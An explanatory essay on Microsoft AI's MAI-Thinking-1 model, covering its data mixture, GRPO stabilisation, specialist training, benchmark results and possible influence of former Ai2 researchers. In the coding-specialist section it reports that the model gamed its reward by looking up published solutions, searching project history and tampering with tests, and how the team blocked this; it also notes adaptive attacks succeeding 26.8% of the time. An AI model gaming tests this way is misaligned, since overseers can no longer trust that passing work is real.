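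The team traced the likely cause to two sources of good scientific text that contained many near-copies. These sources made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture. A small model could still learn from them, while a larger one may have already learned what was new in them. This remains a hypothesis because the team does not report a training run on the science mixture without those sources.

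By the usual estimate, the two large runs together took 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about five times the compute for Olmo 3 32B. Ai2 could not have afforded such a check. The tests in Olmix stopped at models with 1 billion parameters, where rankings from much smaller models had held up well. Microsoft's result gives Olmix's developers good reason to trust their small runs less than they did at Ai2.

For the final mixture, the team trained several thousand models with between 760 million and 4 billion active parameters, far larger than the 30-million-parameter models used in Olmix. It divided the data into about ten groups and alternated between adjusting the shares within a group and adjusting the shares of whole groups. Olmix also treats part of a mixture as a block to make the search easier. The team then tested the best candidates in larger trial runs, and this time the best mixture did not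 change with scale.

Mid-training used another 3.55 trillion tokens, 55% of them code and 35% science or mathematics. The team set the shares within each group using microanneals, Ai2's short test runs on one source at a time. It kept the learning rate above zero throughout, whereas OLMo 2's mid-training recipe lowered it to zero. In pre-training, the team had found that lowering the rate less gave better results after reinforcement learning.

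### Reasoning without borrowed examples

Olmo 3 was trained on reasoning traces from other models before its reinforcement learning began. Microsoft trained its model without such traces, apart from any that its filters missed in web data. The model therefore had to learn useful ways of reasoning through trial and error, which takes thousands of training steps, and a run that long can fail at many points.

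The team used GRPO, which rewards answers that do better than others to the same question, and made two changes to keep it stable. The first adjusts how much likelier a token can become in one round. Microsoft AI limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one with

clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1/(1 − ε) + k).

With the team's value of ε = 0.6, the ratio can fall to 0.4 or rise to 2.5 + k before the limit applies. After each step, the program checks the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices of the next token are. If entropy is below the target of 0.3, k rises by 0.25, which lets unusual tokens gain probability faster, and if it is above the target, k falls by the same amount. Because k stays between 0 and 2.5, the upper limit stays between 2.5 and 5.

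The second change limits how much a single token in a wrong answer can affect an update. Standard GRPO has no such limit when the token has become more likely, so one that is now 200 times more likely than before could dominate the whole update. The team discards such cases by capping the ratio of new to old probability at 50. Its formula also omits the KL penalty that Tülu 3 uses to hold the model near its starting point.

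To avoid wasting work on questions that are too easy or too hard, the program first samples 16 answers to each question and drops the question if fewer than 5% or more than 80% are correct. It generates a full group of 128 answers only for the questions that remain. Generating answers still takes most of the computing power. In the largest job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated text and 768 updated the model.

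When a run collapsed, going back to an earlier snapshot often didn't help, because the damage had begun long before the scores fell. So the team used self-distillation. It took a mid-trained model that had not been through the failed run, trained it on about a million of the run's successful answers, and then resumed reinforcement learning. The team used the same method to transfer skills to each new base model.

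Answers from several late snapshots worked better than those from the last one alone, probably because they were more varied. Including traces that ended in wrong answers made little difference, much as Self-Instruct and SERA had found with their faulty examples.

The traces show some of what the model learned. The answer to one competition problem is the sum of three numbers that satisfy a condition. An early version of the model guessed candidates from numbers in the question and answered 704. A later version worked out four candidates, 8, 32, 200 and 512, tested each one, rejected 512 and correctly answered 240.

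### Three specialists in one model

Microsoft AI trained three specialist models before combining them. It trained the first on more than 5 million problems in science, mathematics and competitive programming, many extracted from textbooks and academic papers. A program could check most of the answers, as in Tülu 3.

The second specialist learned to edit software and use other tools. Its coding tasks came from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. The team started with 102 million of them on GitHub and kept 4.87 million that were linked to a reported issue and included tests. The team then built and checked a working copy of each project, which left 265,617 usable tasks. To earn the reward, the model had to make the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. SERA, the project Farhadi advised, had avoided this work by not using unit tests.

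The model also cheated by looking up the published solution online, searching the project's history for it, or tampering with the tests. The team restricted internet access, removed later changes from the history and restored the test files before grading. It also used a language model to detect cheating, because some tricks were hard to block in advance.

Microsoft's team trained the third specialist to be helpful and safe, which meant combining rewards that conflict. Hajishirzi's group had faced the same problem with IFBench, where Pyatkin and colleagues added the rewards together. Microsoft's team ranked the goals instead. For prompts about following instructions, general quality counts only when the answers in a group follow the instructions equally well. An unsafe answer gets the lowest reward, however well written it is. The team had found that the reward model gave at least 3 out of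 5 to 87.8% of answers that broke its safety policy.

That is stricter than Tülu 3, which became somewhat less safe in its later training stages. But attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded 26.8% of the time, about as often as against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft AI also left structured tests of dangerous capabilities out of the release.

The team merged the three specialists by training one model on examples from all of them, then applying a short round of reinforcement learning. Science and coding supplied 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, because their reasoning traces are long. Microsoft had enough compute to train the merged model this way. Task arithmetic, which Farhadi and Hajishirzi had helped develop, would have needed less, but it had lost some accuracy in their tests.

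The team also used language models to write many of the instructions and simulated workplaces for post-training, and to judge many of the answers. It does not name all of these models, so outsiders can't check how far the ban on distilling other companies' models extends to the judges, whose judgments can also influence the model being trained.

### A good mid-sized model, already behind

In its launch post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), Microsoft AI called the model "toe-to-toe" with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The claim is fair for that test, but other results were less favorable. The rival models' scores below come from their developers, so the testing conditions may differ.

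| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | not reported | not reported |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | not reported | 80.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 52.8 | not reported | 53.4 | 57.7 | 55.4 |
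| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 67.9 |

The model was weak on Terminal-Bench, probably because the team had not trained it on tasks of that kind. Before post-training, the base model predicted held-out text better than several open-weight models with a similar number of active parameters, but not as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is larger.

Human raters compared answers to 1,276 prompts. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, with the rest tied, but preferred Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52% to 43%. MAI-Thinking-1 did better on style and brevity, but not on accuracy. Some of the prompts came from Copilot conversations, which were also a source of prompts for training the model's style, so the test may have favoured it a little, as the Molmo team's human evaluation had favoured Molmo.

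In Microsoft's own runs of IFBench, a test written by Hajishirzi's group, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 69 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 50. Ai2's much smaller Olmo 3.1 Think 32B had already reached 68.1. Microsoft and Ai2 both trained their models with checkable instructions, which seems to matter more for this test than size does.

MAI-Thinking-1 was in public preview by 12 August, and Microsoft AI still listed it as its latest reasoning model in October. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek were ahead of it on most of these tests in June. Leading laboratories have released stronger models since then, and as of December 2026 it is well behind them. It is better evidence that Microsoft can build a competent model from scratch than that the company has caught up.

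### Three weeks in spring

Counting 34.7 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens, pre-training and mid-training took about

6 × 34.7 × 10⁹ × 33.55 × 10¹² = 7.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about six times the compute used for Olmo 3 32B. The people from Ai2 had therefore never trained anything this large together, but Microsoft had relevant experience. Lockwood's *MAI-1* describes an earlier Microsoft mixture-of-experts model that used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

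The main pre-training phase appears to have taken about three weeks. Microsoft AI used 8,192 GB200 chips at about 20% of their rated speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for the whole cluster. At that rate, the phase would take 424 hours without interruptions. The team reports that it lost 51 hours to interruptions and slowdowns and that the run was 90% productive, which implies about 510 hours in total. The two figures agree fairly well, given that the first leaves out some of the work in the attention layers. Mid-training would have added at least two days.

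The books and journals in the training data go up to March 2026, so pre-training probably started that month or later. It could have started earlier if a publisher supplied some books before their publication dates. Farhadi's last day at Ai2 was 13 March, and news of all three hires came out in the week of 23 March. If pre-training started on 1 March, it was nearly over by that week, but if it started in April, all three might have been at Microsoft for the whole of it.

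Either way, they arrived too late to shape most of the design. The final network was the fifth generation, and the team had already trained several models with 23 billion active parameters and built the crawler, the filters and the training software. The former Ai2 staff could still have helped with mid-training, merging the specialists or the final tests. These late stages are the closest to the post-training work that Microsoft later confirmed they were doing.

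### Seven citations

The technical report lists "The Microsoft AI Team" as its author, and its table of contents has no section for individual contributors. Its bibliography is the next best place to look. Of about 200 works, at least seven have Hajishirzi as an author:

| Paper | What Microsoft AI cites it for |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Microanneals to choose mid-training data |
| Olmix | Limits on repeating the same data |
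| Signal and Noise | Testing models by probability instead of correct answers |
| Tülu 3 | Combining different kinds of reward |
| RewardBench | Reward models trained on human preferences |
| IFBench | Checkable instructions, and a test of the finished model |
| FActScore | The risk that a model avoids mistakes by making fewer claims |

The entry for OLMo 2 also names Farhadi. No entry names Ranjay Krishna, although some shorten their author lists. His absence is unsurprising in a report on a text model.

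These citations are good evidence that Microsoft's team knew the work, but it's hard to tell from them how the team learned about it. All seven papers were public before the three researchers changed jobs, though the newest, Olmix, came out only about a month before. The bibliography also includes web pages that the team consulted on 31 May, so someone from Ai2 could have suggested a reference long after the team had settled on the method.

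The microanneals are the most telling case, because Microsoft AI uses Ai2's own word for a specific procedure and cites the paper that introduced it. It also used them after pre-training, when some of the procedure's developers may already have been at the company. Microsoft could equally have copied the procedure from the paper, which had been public for more than a year.

Other similarities probably have a common source. The team made up people to vary its tool-use tasks, as Tülu 3 had done for its training problems, but it cites a different paper for the idea. The team's training framework is called YOLO, short for "You Only Launch Once". The name may be a joke about Farhadi's YOLO detector, but the bibliography does not include the detector's paper.

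### Pictures, speech and models for one workplace

Microsoft launched MAI-Thinking-1 with six other models. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tops Google in image generation while playing catch-up on reasoning* (2026), MAI-Image-2.5 ranked second in a public ranking of image generators, behind OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and ahead of Google's Nano Banana models. MAI-Transcribe-1.5 turns speech into text in 43 languages. MAI-Voice-2 generates speech in 15 languages and can imitate a voice from a short sample.

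By mid-October, Microsoft AI had released newer versions of all three models, as well as MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a lightweight coding model for GitHub Copilot. These versions came out after the hires, so the timing no longer rules out a contribution from the three researchers. But Microsoft's short descriptions cover features and prices, not training methods. Molmo answers questions about pictures, which is a different task from making them. MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system whose results Microsoft published in October, is also a poor test of the researchers' influence, since none of them is known for medical work.

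Frontier Tuning, the service that adapts MAI models to a customer, is closer to Farhadi's interests. Microsoft AI argues that a customer's most valuable data is the record of steps an agent takes to finish a real job. In an accounts department, the record might show the agent reading an invoice, finding the matching order and asking a manager about a price difference. The customer's model can then practise such jobs in a simulated workplace that only the customer can use.

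Like SERA's training on a single project, Frontier Tuning is based on the idea that a modest model can do well if it is trained thoroughly on one workplace. SERA was trained on a stronger model's examples, while Frontier Tuning uses reinforcement learning. Microsoft presented Frontier Tuning on the same day as MAI-Thinking-1, so it must have planned at least part of the service before Farhadi arrived.

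Microsoft also wants to run its models outside the data centre, as Farhadi did at Xnor.ai. In the June keynote, Microsoft AI said MAI models were coming to the N1X, a chip for Windows computers. It did not say that they would use one-bit weights or nested networks to fit on the chip.

### Matches and mismatches

The next table compares these products with the three research records. "No evidence" means Microsoft has not yet released a model that would test the prediction.

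| Feature | Researchers' record | MAI models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Many small runs, microanneals and low-noise tests (mainly Hajishirzi) | The same methods with much larger test runs | Match |
| Verifiable rewards | Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 (Hajishirzi) | Main training signal for mathematics, science and code | Match |
| Distillation in language models | Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SERA learned from other companies' models | Microsoft rules it out | Mismatch |
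| Openness | Weights, data and code (all three) | Detailed report, but no public data or full training code | Mismatch |
| Image input | Molmo answers questions about pictures (mainly Krishna) | MAI-Thinking-1 works with text | No evidence |
| Small models | Efficient models for modest hardware (Farhadi) | Lightweight Flash models and plans for Windows computers | Match |
| New network designs | One-bit weights and nested models (Farhadi) | A mixture of experts built mostly from known parts | Mismatch |
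| Combining skills | Adding changes in weights (Farhadi and Hajishirzi) | Training one model on three specialists' answers | Mismatch |

A match is useful evidence only if Microsoft would probably have done something else without the researchers. Most large developers now use verifiable rewards and sell small versions of their models, so we would expect those two matches even if the researchers had stayed at Ai2. The match in data selection is stronger evidence because the methods agree in unusual detail. It also fits Langford's complaint that Microsoft AI's leaders put data ahead of new designs.

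The mismatches on distillation and openness come from company policy. The Decoder reported that developers could now fine-tune the weights themselves, but Microsoft still withholds the full list of its datasets, for legal and competitive reasons among others. Microsoft AI did publish its data mixture, many of its training settings and a failed prediction about data, which is more than a company needs to reveal to sell a model. In October it published a further account of its pre-training.

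Microsoft's position on distillation is closest to that of Krishna's Molmo team, which refused to train on other companies' image captions. Microsoft justifies its rule by saying that a model's abilities should be "learned, not inherited". The company adopted the rule before Krishna could have influenced it, but he would find it easier to work under than would a researcher whose methods depended on a stronger teacher model.
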